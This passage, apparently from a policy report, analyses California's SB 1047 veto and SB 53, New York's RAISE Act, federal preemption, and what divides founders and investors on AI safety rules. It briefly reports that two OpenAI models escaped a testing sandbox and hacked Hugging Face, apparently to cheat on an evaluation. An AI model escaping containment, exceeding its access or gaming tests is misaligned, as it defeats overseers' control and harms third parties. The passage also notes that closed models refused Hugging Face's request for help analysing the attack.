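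Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection was that it selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. He wrote that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

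Newsom shared some of the opponents' concern for innovation and noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he disagreed with opponents who saw no problem to solve or thought California had no role in regulating threats to national security. He wrote that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing, and he agreed with Wiener that government could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

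His main objection was that the bill left out small but dangerous models, while the founders had complained in their letters that it might reach too many companies. A law that also covered those models would reach more companies, including start-ups. It could be less burdensome if it applied only to risky uses, as many opponents wanted, but a developer can't always know in advance how people will use a general model.

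Lawmakers did not override the veto. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng credited several people with helping to defeat the bill, including Tan, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, and Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Their campaign may have influenced Newsom, but he did not name them in his veto message or repeat the claims about prison and a ban on open source.

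### How far the letters represent founders

The 140 founders who signed Y Combinator's letter are a small share of those the bill might have affected. NVCA counted over 4,200 AI start-ups in California that had raised venture capital since 2020. Even if every signature came from a different one of these start-ups, only about 3% of them would have signed. Many of the others may never have received the letter, so they were not necessarily neutral or in favour of the bill.

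How the letter's signatures were collected matters more than their number. Y Combinator gathered them from founders in its own programme in less than 48 hours, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a Politico newsletter. Y Combinator had funded these founders, and few can have had time to study the bill. Some may have signed mainly out of trust in Y Combinator. The letter could not have measured disagreement, because founders who supported the bill had no way to record their support on it.

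*Open Letter*, which also called for a veto, collected 228 names through a public form and listed professors first. Its signers were people who cared enough to add their names, so the list again doesn't show what others thought. Notion's letter is also limited evidence, because it represents one company and may draw heavily on Last's own views.

Some organisations also appear more than once or share their wording. Engine wrote its own letter and then signed a joint request for a veto, listed in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. NVCA's August letter repeats, almost exactly, a sentence about "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation" from an earlier letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*. NVCA also quoted a test for "hazardous capability" that does not match the wording Andreessen Horowitz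 had quoted four days earlier, so it was probably working from an out-of-date version of the bill. Several letters making the same argument are therefore weaker evidence than several people reaching the same conclusion independently.

No survey of a random sample of founders seems to have asked about SB 1047. The letters are better evidence about investors than about founders, because Andreessen Horowitz spoke for itself and NVCA spoke for its members. But an association's official position can hide disagreement among its members, and neither organisation published a vote.

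## Why did SB 53 become law when SB 1047 did not?

The California legislature passed both bills, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, imposes much less on developers. It makes developers of frontier models disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, but it neither forbids them to release a dangerous model nor adds to their liability for harm. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI and Meta spoke well of it once it was law. Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, arguing mainly that states should not write such rules.

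### What SB 53 requires

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. These include how the developer uses outside testers, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

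A large developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must send the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Developers may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish.

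The whistleblower rules cover few employees but give them fairly strong protection. A large developer must offer them an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, and only from large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report a critical incident faces no civil penalty. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is only 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

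| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some costly fine-tuned models | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety duties | Take reasonable care, test before release, be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
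| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not forbidden |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Liability for harm | Attorney general could sue for damages | Existing law only |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; penalties up to 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeat violations | Attorney general; penalties up to $1 million per violation |

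### The governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Their June 2025 report favoured a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they handle risks and others check the disclosures. Wiener then wrote the recommendations into SB 53, so a second veto would have meant rejecting much of the advice Newsom had requested.

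However, the final bill departed from that advice in two ways. The group had supported independent evaluation, but SB 53 does not require audits. The group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies can also build powerful models, but most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with high revenue. Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers only models trained with the most computing power, which Newsom gave as his main reason for vetoing the earlier bill. The lighter burden on companies therefore explains his signature better than his stated objections to SB 1047 do.

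Lawmakers eased SB 53's requirements late in the process. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes intended to answer opponents' concerns. The changes removed annual audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The committee had earlier approved the bill with the audits by 10 votes to 0, so lawmakers had shown little resistance to stricter rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

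### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the bill was amended. The bill largely follows the design Anthropic proposed in 2024, in which developers choose the contents of their own safety plans. The company wanted parts of the bill to be stricter, requiring developers to give more detail about their tests and allowing regulators to update the rules.

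OpenAI was less direct and did not name SB 53 in its letter to Newsom of 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Writing for the company, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had agreed to federal testing, so under his proposal state law would have added little to its existing commitments. The final bill granted a small part of this request by allowing the state to accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict.

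OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). After Newsom signed it, OpenAI said it was pleased that the law offered a path to harmonisation with the federal government, and Meta called the law "a positive step". Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* notes that neither company had openly championed the bill. Praising a law that has already passed carries little risk for a company, so it is weak evidence of support.

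Andreessen Horowitz also opposed SB 53, but its main objection was different from the one it made in 2024. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, acknowledged that SB 53 took some account of start-ups' needs. He told Reuters, as quoted by Industry Insider — California, that the bill's biggest danger was the precedent it set for states to govern the national AI market, which could leave start-ups facing "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes".

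Trade groups had more practical complaints. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further. In a joint letter, they called a $1 million penalty excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also objected that the bill largely spared small developers, whose models might be just as dangerous. The bill's opponents were probably divided on this point, since Andreessen Horowitz is unlikely to have wanted the bill to cover more small developers.

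The Assembly committee's list of supporters and opponents does not include Google or Y Combinator. Their absence does not show that they were neutral, because the list also omits OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, which were not neutral. Y Combinator does not seem to have organised another founders' letter like the one against SB 1047. The listed supporters are mostly advocacy groups and unions, but they include a few AI start-ups, such as Elicit, which makes a research assistant.

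### Why companies resisted less

SB 53's lighter duties best explain why the labs changed their positions. The bill dropped the rules on shutdown, release and liability that had alarmed them most in 2024. Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Some supporters of free markets also found this kind of rule acceptable. AEI, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

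But companies had helped make the bill lighter by opposing it. Resistance was weaker at the end perhaps partly because earlier resistance had succeeded.

The labs' existing practices also made the duties easier to meet. According to the law's preamble, the major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that did so. The law still constrains these companies, because they can no longer quietly abandon the practice. Anthropic saw this as an advantage, since competition might otherwise tempt labs to disclose less. But OpenAI lobbied against the bill even though it already had a framework, so existing practice alone cannot explain a company's position.

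There is less evidence that companies had moved their effort to Washington. The opponents' arguments had clearly become more focused on federal law. McCune objected on the question of which government should regulate, and Lehane asked California in his letter to rely on federal and European arrangements. But it is not clear that opponents were spending less effort in California. The industry would not have won so many amendments in Sacramento if it had largely given up there, and Project Liberty, in a newsletter drawing on Politico's reporting, describes last-minute interventions and shifting alliances over SB 53.

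### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. The super PAC Leading the Future later announced that it would oppose Bores. Like SB 1047, the original text of the RAISE Act prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

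Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of it with a version of California's law. Legislators resisted, and she signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after they agreed to amend it the following month. The agreed version has no ban on release and uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

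New York still went further than California in some respects. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours and describe their safety measures "in detail". A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and charge the large ones for its costs. The law is due to take effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it.

New York's experience supports the view that lighter duties made these laws possible, since the governor accepted the bill only after the release ban was removed. It also weakens the warning about a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier models, because New York copied much of California's law.

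### The dispute over preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. According to Project Liberty, the proposed moratorium united state lawmakers in wanting to keep their authority over AI.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He also used the order to threaten some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order did not cancel any state law, because a president generally needs an act of Congress or a court ruling to do that. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

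Founders and investors have several reasons to prefer federal rules. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for Andreessen Horowitz, argues that differing state laws burden small companies most, because a company needs lawyers to study each state's law however little it sells there. Lehane argued that federal agencies can test models using secret information and national security expertise that states don't have, and that Chinese companies are unlikely to obey state laws.

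Andreessen Horowitz also makes a constitutional argument. The firm's *Who Regulates AI* accepts that states may punish harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud. But it says that a state sets a standard for the whole country when it decides how companies build models. Courts already limit state laws that place an excessive burden on trade between states, under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Ramaswamy and Perault, from the firm, complain that judges almost never have good enough data to weigh such a law's costs against its benefits. If they are right, the firm's claim about the cost to start-ups is equally hard to check.

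That claim is also stronger for some AI laws than for others. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A small company that buys such software could have to follow different rules in different states, but frontier AI laws place no duties on a start-up that doesn't train a frontier model.

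Critics suspect that preemption would leave no rules in place, because Congress could block state laws without passing its own, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) give the critics some support in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, where they write that inaction by Congress does not entitle states to fill the gap with sweeping laws. On that view, if Congress does nothing, nobody may set broad rules for how companies develop models. According to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*, about 300 state lawmakers signed a letter against curbing state AI laws, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also defended the states' right to act.

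Andreessen Horowitz responded to some of this pressure by publishing a roadmap for federal legislation. But people who ask for a federal standard can want very different things. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, urged Congress to follow its example from the 1990s, when it let the internet grow with little regulation. Anthropic also preferred federal rules but supported SB 53 because it did not want to wait for Washington to agree. A company's attitude to state laws while Congress is undecided is therefore better evidence of whether it wants binding rules than its support for a federal standard is.

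### SB 53 in practice

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan for complying, on 19 December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025).

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the models were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some deception of the developer can count without injury. Wiener said Newsom should have signed SB 1047, the earlier,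 broader bill.

The hack also shows a weakness in the proposal to regulate only harmful uses of AI. The models were still inside the company that made them, so no customer was misusing them. Existing laws against hacking might apply afterwards, but they would not require a developer to monitor its models during testing.

In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to require such monitoring and stronger security for models in development. Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had already accepted large costs and delays to improve its security, so a legal requirement would mainly raise costs for developers that had not.

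California then passed two laws on independent audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed both, and other accounts give the date as 9 September. Neither law requires labs to undergo an audit (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors that developers may choose to hire, and courts may consider these audits in later lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to join a state register from 2029 and meet standards of independence. Senator McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country, but WilmerHale says Connecticut and Virginia had already passed similar ones.

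Accounts also differ on when the state must publish its criteria for approving auditors. Moses gives 1 May 2027, while another account gives 1 January 2028. Newsom ordered agencies on 18 September to carry out both laws faster, which may explain the difference. For now, Illinois is ahead of California in requiring audits, because its law makes them compulsory from 2028.

Newsom's order also asked for proposals to strengthen SB 53. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the resulting recommendations, which go further than SB 1047 in some respects. They include safety standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing throughout development, and state powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit recursive self-improvement. None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January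 2027, so his successor and the legislature will have to decide. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, though Moses notes that an urgent bill can take effect sooner if it passes with a two-thirds vote.

By late 2026, there was no sign that the attorney general had fined anyone under SB 53. The state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027, so the public still knows little about how well the law works. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says officials still have to settle basic matters, such as how detailed the safety frameworks should be. Its co-authors include Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic.

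SB 53 also remained in force despite the federal campaign against state AI laws. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge these laws, and Moses lists California's among its targets. Congress had not yet passed a law to override them.

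## What separates supporters of AI safety rules from opponents?

Founders and investors with similar views on taxes, unions and markets have taken opposite sides on AI safety rules, so a general dislike of regulation cannot explain who supports them. Voters also distinguish between regulating AI and regulating business in general. In *National AI Toplines*, a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 61% of Republicans worried more that the government would regulate business too much than too little, but 62% worried more that it would regulate AI too little. At least a fifth of Republicans polled must therefore have held both views.

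Founders' and investors' positions on AI safety rules might depend on their business interests, their beliefs about how large and near the danger is, or their political allies. These explanations often predict the same position. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups and its founders endorsed Trump, so either business interests or political allies could explain its opposition to SB 1047. Cases where the explanations predict different positions are more useful for judging between them.

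### Who pays for a safety rule?

If business interests determine companies' positions, companies should support rules that cost them little and burden their competitors. The economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this theory, known as regulatory capture, to AI because the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms control much of the money and computing power.

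Small companies have the most to fear from costs that are the same for companies of every size. An example would be a rule that made every developer spend a hypothetical $1 million a year on lawyers, tests and an audit.

| Who pays | Combined annual budget | Compliance cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One start-up | $10 million | $1 million | 10% |
| 40 start-ups with the same investor | $400 million | $40 million | 10% |
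| One medium-sized company | $400 million | $1 million | 0.25% |
| One frontier AI lab | $10 billion | $1 million | 0.01% |

The cost is a thousand times larger relative to the start-up's budget than to the lab's. The start-up's investor cannot reduce this burden by holding shares in many start-ups, because each one pays separately. A venture firm therefore has more reason to resist fixed costs than the owner of a single company the size of the firm's whole portfolio.

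If a rule exempts small companies and applies only to a large AI lab, the lab might raise its prices by 0.01% to recover the cost of complying. A start-up that spends $2 million a year on the lab's models would then pay an extra $200. SB 53 largely spares small developers, so compliance costs alone give most start-ups little reason to oppose it. They would have a better reason to oppose a rule that delayed a model they needed or kept a free one off the market.

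Some costs of safety rules grow with the size of the lab. A delayed release loses more money when more customers are waiting, and SB 1047 tied its penalties to the cost of training. These costs may be why OpenAI opposed that bill, although it could easily afford the paperwork, and later expressed support for New York's lighter law. Business interest can explain both decisions, but the opposition to SB 1047 doesn't fit the simpler idea that large companies welcome regulation.

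Start-ups that rent AI models want low prices, but they also need their own customers' trust. Notion and many of the start-ups behind Y Combinator's letter were in this position but took opposite sides on SB 1047, so their place in the market did not determine their stance.

### The Little Tech campaign

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set out a political programme based on the interests of start-ups. They argued that successful companies seek regulatory capture to "pull the rope ladder up behind them", and called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. They promised to judge politicians only by their support for start-ups, "regardless of party".

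A year earlier, Andreessen had said that bad-faith actors had taken over legitimate calls for AI regulation to create favourable conditions for themselves (Fortune, 2023). Critics accuse him of self-interest too. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that he and Horowitz oppose strong consumer protection, including action against fraud, because it could reduce the value of their firm's investments. Even if both accusations are true, they don't settle whether a particular AI rule is good.

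The campaign now has its own lobbying groups. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator helped launch the American Innovators Network, which represents small technology companies. Y Combinator is also a founding member and one of the largest funders of the newer Little Tech Association, along with the privacy company Proton, the coding company Replit and the review site Yelp. The association has about 200 members, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*.

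Start-ups can want more regulation if it falls on larger competitors. The association wants checks on the biggest companies. In a YouGov poll of 1,275 American adults that it commissioned in July 2026, 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against technology companies. Support for such checks could divide start-ups from their investors, since Andreessen and Horowitz had complained about regulators who stopped large companies from buying small ones.

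The contrast between Little Tech and the giants also has limits. *AI for Startups*, published by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), sets out the firm's views and Microsoft's side by side.

### The July 2026 letter on open-weight models

Microsoft and the Little Tech investors were on the same side again in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Kimi K3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on coding tests, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Reports followed that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models, but a White House official called those reports "baseless speculation".

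Nearly 200 start-ups asked the administration, through the Little Tech Association, to use narrow safeguards instead of a ban. Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle, predicted that a ban would immediately put hundreds of companies out of business and force the others to buy from Anthropic.

A sudden collapse on that scale looks unlikely, judging by a survey of people who build AI products. In *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), 45% of 1,048 respondents used open-weight models, but over 90% of those also used closed ones, so most users of open models already had another supplier. Higher prices could still have hurt them, since 53% of all respondents named cost among their three main considerations in choosing a model. The respondents do not represent the whole industry, and the published figures do not separate Chinese models from American ones.

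On 24 July a wider group of companies published an open letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. NVIDIA's early copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, lists 25 signatories, including Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Microsoft's later copy (2026), which has the same title, adds Google, OpenAI, SpaceX and Notion, among many others. By early August 235 companies had signed, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

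The signatories argued that open-weight models reduce costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let outside researchers find and fix flaws. They accepted that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public, but they opposed "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation, which uses one model's outputs to train another. They did not reject safety testing, so a signature is not evidence of opposition to AI safety rules in general. Notion signed this letter after supporting SB 1047.

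Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains which companies signed a letter supporting open-weight AI mainly by how they make money. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train and run models, whereas a lab that sells access to a closed model loses customers if a free one is good enough. Anthropic sells closed models and did not sign, which fits this explanation. But Google and OpenAI also offer mostly closed models, and both signed. Signing put little of their business at risk, because the letter did not commit anyone to publishing a model.

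Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that barring American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop terrorists or hostile governments. He wanted the United States to keep powerful chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

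Parts of this programme would help Anthropic's business. Distillation lets competitors benefit from its work, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science chief, had accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. A compulsory test might also be harder for open-weight developers to pass because, as Amodei noted, it is very difficult to put safeguards on their models or monitor how people use them.

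But a ban on Chinese models would have helped Anthropic more directly, and Amodei argued against it. His statement is weaker evidence than an unprompted one would be, because critics had already accused the company of wanting a ban. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models. That doesn't necessarily contradict his statement, since a company can seek limits on chips and distillation without seeking a ban on the finished models.

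Anthropic also objected when the government restricted the company's models. In June 2026 it switched off two models worldwide because of a federal export-control order, which it called disproportionate, according to The Next Web. It pointed out that competitors' models had the same capability. Self-interest would explain the objection, but so would a sincere belief that equally dangerous models should face the same rules.

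### How dangerous do founders and executives think AI is?

Amodei and the letter's signatories also disagreed about the danger of wide access to models. The signatories thought it would help defenders find weaknesses. Amodei thought it was at least as likely to help attackers, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly but developing a defence would take years.

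Both sides can cite that month's hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It supports the view that capable models are hard to control. But Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed commercial models refused to help for security reasons, so the company used open models.

If beliefs about AI's dangers determine positions on regulation, people who think a catastrophe is likely and near should support strict rules even when those rules would hurt their business. Musk has called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and supported SB 1047, although it might have covered his own company's models. Amodei, who eventually gave the bill cautious support, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%.

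Altman fits the pattern less well. He has called superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but OpenAI opposed the bill. A person can fear AI and still think a particular bill is badly written or that the wrong government is proposing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes all three men.

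To test this explanation on less famous founders, researchers would have to ask each one both how dangerous they think AI is and which rules they support. The available polls mostly cover other groups or other kinds of risk.

In June 2023, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale polled 119 chief executives at an online summit. Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reports that 8% thought AI could destroy humanity in five years and 34% in ten, while 58% said it could never happen and they were "not worried". None of these answers fits someone who thought it might happen in 30 years. The question was also about what AI could do, so an executive who saw a tiny chance of disaster might have given the same answer as one who expected it. The executives came from many industries and included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, so the poll does not measure technology founders' beliefs.

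Two accounts conflict on the results of another question in the poll. Egan reports that 58% said the potential catastrophe was not overstated. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reports that 58% did not think AI could have catastrophic implications. If Egan is right, at least 16% of the executives thought AI could never destroy humanity but did not think the danger was overstated, perhaps because they had smaller disasters in mind.

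Later that year, the venture firm Amplify Partners surveyed 841 people working in AI engineering, including some founders of small start-ups. It asked for their "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI causes a disaster. The average was about 40%, although most people answered below 50% and 12% saw no chance, according to Techopedia's *AI Engineers Think There is a 40% Chance AI Kills Humanity*. Amplify did not define the term or give a time period, so some respondents may have been estimating the chance of human extinction and others the chance of something much milder.

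Both polls are now mainly of historical interest because AI has advanced so far since 2023. Founders and chief technology officers were the largest group of respondents (23%) in the survey for Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), but the report contains no new estimate of p(doom).

Yaron reports that 67% of respondents to the 2026 survey expected a leading lab to declare within five years that it had achieved artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. This is some evidence of how soon people expect powerful AI, but a lab could make that declaration for publicity, and people who expect such AI soon do not necessarily fear it.

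Recent surveys of executives and investors mostly cover commercial risks. In February 2026, 60% of 142 chief executives named AI or new technology as a top concern (Axios, *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now*, 2026). In another survey, about 30% of chief executives named AI as a societal or technological risk for 2026, with worries including uncertain returns, missing skills and changing regulation (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *CEO and C-Suite ESG Priorities for 2026*).

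In Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey*, 73% of 56 venture investors thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. An investor could believe this and still oppose every law on catastrophic risk.

A letter from employees of frontier AI companies is better evidence that fear can outweigh business interest. Willison describes the letter, dated 28 July 2026, in which 1,324 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. A slowdown could reduce the value of employees' shares, though they would lose less if it also held back their competitors. The signatories chose to take part, so the letter does not show what most lab employees think.

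### Do political allies decide?

Party alliance may not decide whether technology leaders support AI safety rules. If it did, Trump's supporters would oppose the rules and Democrats' supporters would favour them, and some of the evidence fits this pattern. American Innovators Network's *AIN Praises White House Leadership on AI* commends Trump for his policy on Chinese AI, and Andreessen and Horowitz backed both Trump and lighter regulation. But trade groups often praise whichever government is in power, and Andreessen attacked the motives behind AI regulation in July 2023, a year before he endorsed Trump, a decision based partly on AI policy. His views on AI therefore seem to have influenced his choice of party more than the reverse.

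Other cases contradict this explanation. Musk endorsed Trump and supported SB 1047 in the same summer. Two years later, Andreessen Horowitz signed the open-weights letter alongside Box, whose head, Aaron Levie, had supported Harris.

A party that has no settled position is also hard to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered a voluntary system in which the government could review powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Five Democratic senators then pressed the administration for details.

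Republicans also differed over open-weight models. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, publicly championed them. Senator Tom Cotton also wanted American leadership in AI but worried that American companies increasingly relied on Chinese models (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). A founder who wanted to be loyal to Trump's party could have found allies there for quite different policies.

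### Can beliefs be separated from business?

Party is the weakest of the three explanations, but it is hard to say whether business or belief matters more, because each can influence the other. Amodei was working on the risks of AI before Anthropic existed, so the company's interests cannot have been the original source of his concern. People who worry about AI may choose to found or join companies that market themselves as careful, and rules would then suit both their beliefs and their business. Business interests can also shape beliefs, since someone who has invested heavily in open-weight models has a reason to be convinced by arguments that they are safe.

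Broockman and colleagues' 2017 tests of self-interest do not settle whether business interest or belief separates supporters from opponents, because they concerned prices and economic regulation. Business interest seems to best predict positions on rules that directly affect what a company sells, as with Nvidia and open-weight models. Belief better explains why Musk and Notion supported a bill that offered them no obvious commercial advantage. Comparing start-ups that all rent models and have similar budgets would be a fairer test, since their founders would have similar amounts of money at stake but might disagree about how dangerous AI is.

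## Why do libertarians call AI safety governance more dangerous than AI?

Some opponents of AI safety rules argue that the power needed to enforce them could do more damage than AI itself. This claim goes well beyond founders' complaints about the cost and vague wording of SB 1047. Its best-known proponents, the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, have very different views of AI. Thiel accepts that AI could destroy civilisation. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists "existential risk", the usual term for threats to humanity's survival, as one of the names for a campaign to demoralise society.

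These entrepreneurs' arguments are more libertarian than their overall politics. Thiel calls himself a "humble classical liberal" but mocks "lame libertarian abstractions". Andreessen says his outlook is not a political philosophy, and he accepts a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. Most founders in the 2017 survey also rejected the libertarian idea of a minimal state, so few of them are likely to agree with all of this argument.

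### Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel told the Hoover Institution in October 2024 that the Antichrist, who in Christian prophecy rules the world before its end, can stand for a person, an ideology or a system. Two works of fiction from the early 1900s, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, imagine such a ruler but never properly explain why everyone submits. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the explanation, because people who believe that technology could kill everyone may accept a world government that offers "peace and safety", a phrase he takes from the New Testament.

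Thiel objects to a world state because it would have no rival to check it and its subjects could not leave. He compares it to an East Germany with no escape, and expects its taxes to be high for that reason. A 1946 film about the atomic bomb presented the choice as "one world or none", which favours a single government because the only alternative is destruction. Thiel restates the choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon" so that both options sound bad and people look for a third.

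Thiel says people should worry about both dangers, but far more about world government because almost nobody worries about it now. This neglect is a good reason to pay it more attention, but it does not show that world government is the greater danger, since people may neglect a risk because it is small.

Thiel developed the theme in four lectures in 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He said its "legionnaires" were people like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns that AI could kill everyone. Thiel saw parts of the system already in place in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions. He gave no "systematic formula" for resisting it, so it is unclear from the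 lectures which AI rules, if any, he would accept.

Thiel has since published the argument too. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, is more sympathetic and admires Thiel's willingness to use difficult biblical texts. The resemblance is a reason to suspect Thiel's motives, but he could still be right about the regulators.

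### Controlling computers by watching people

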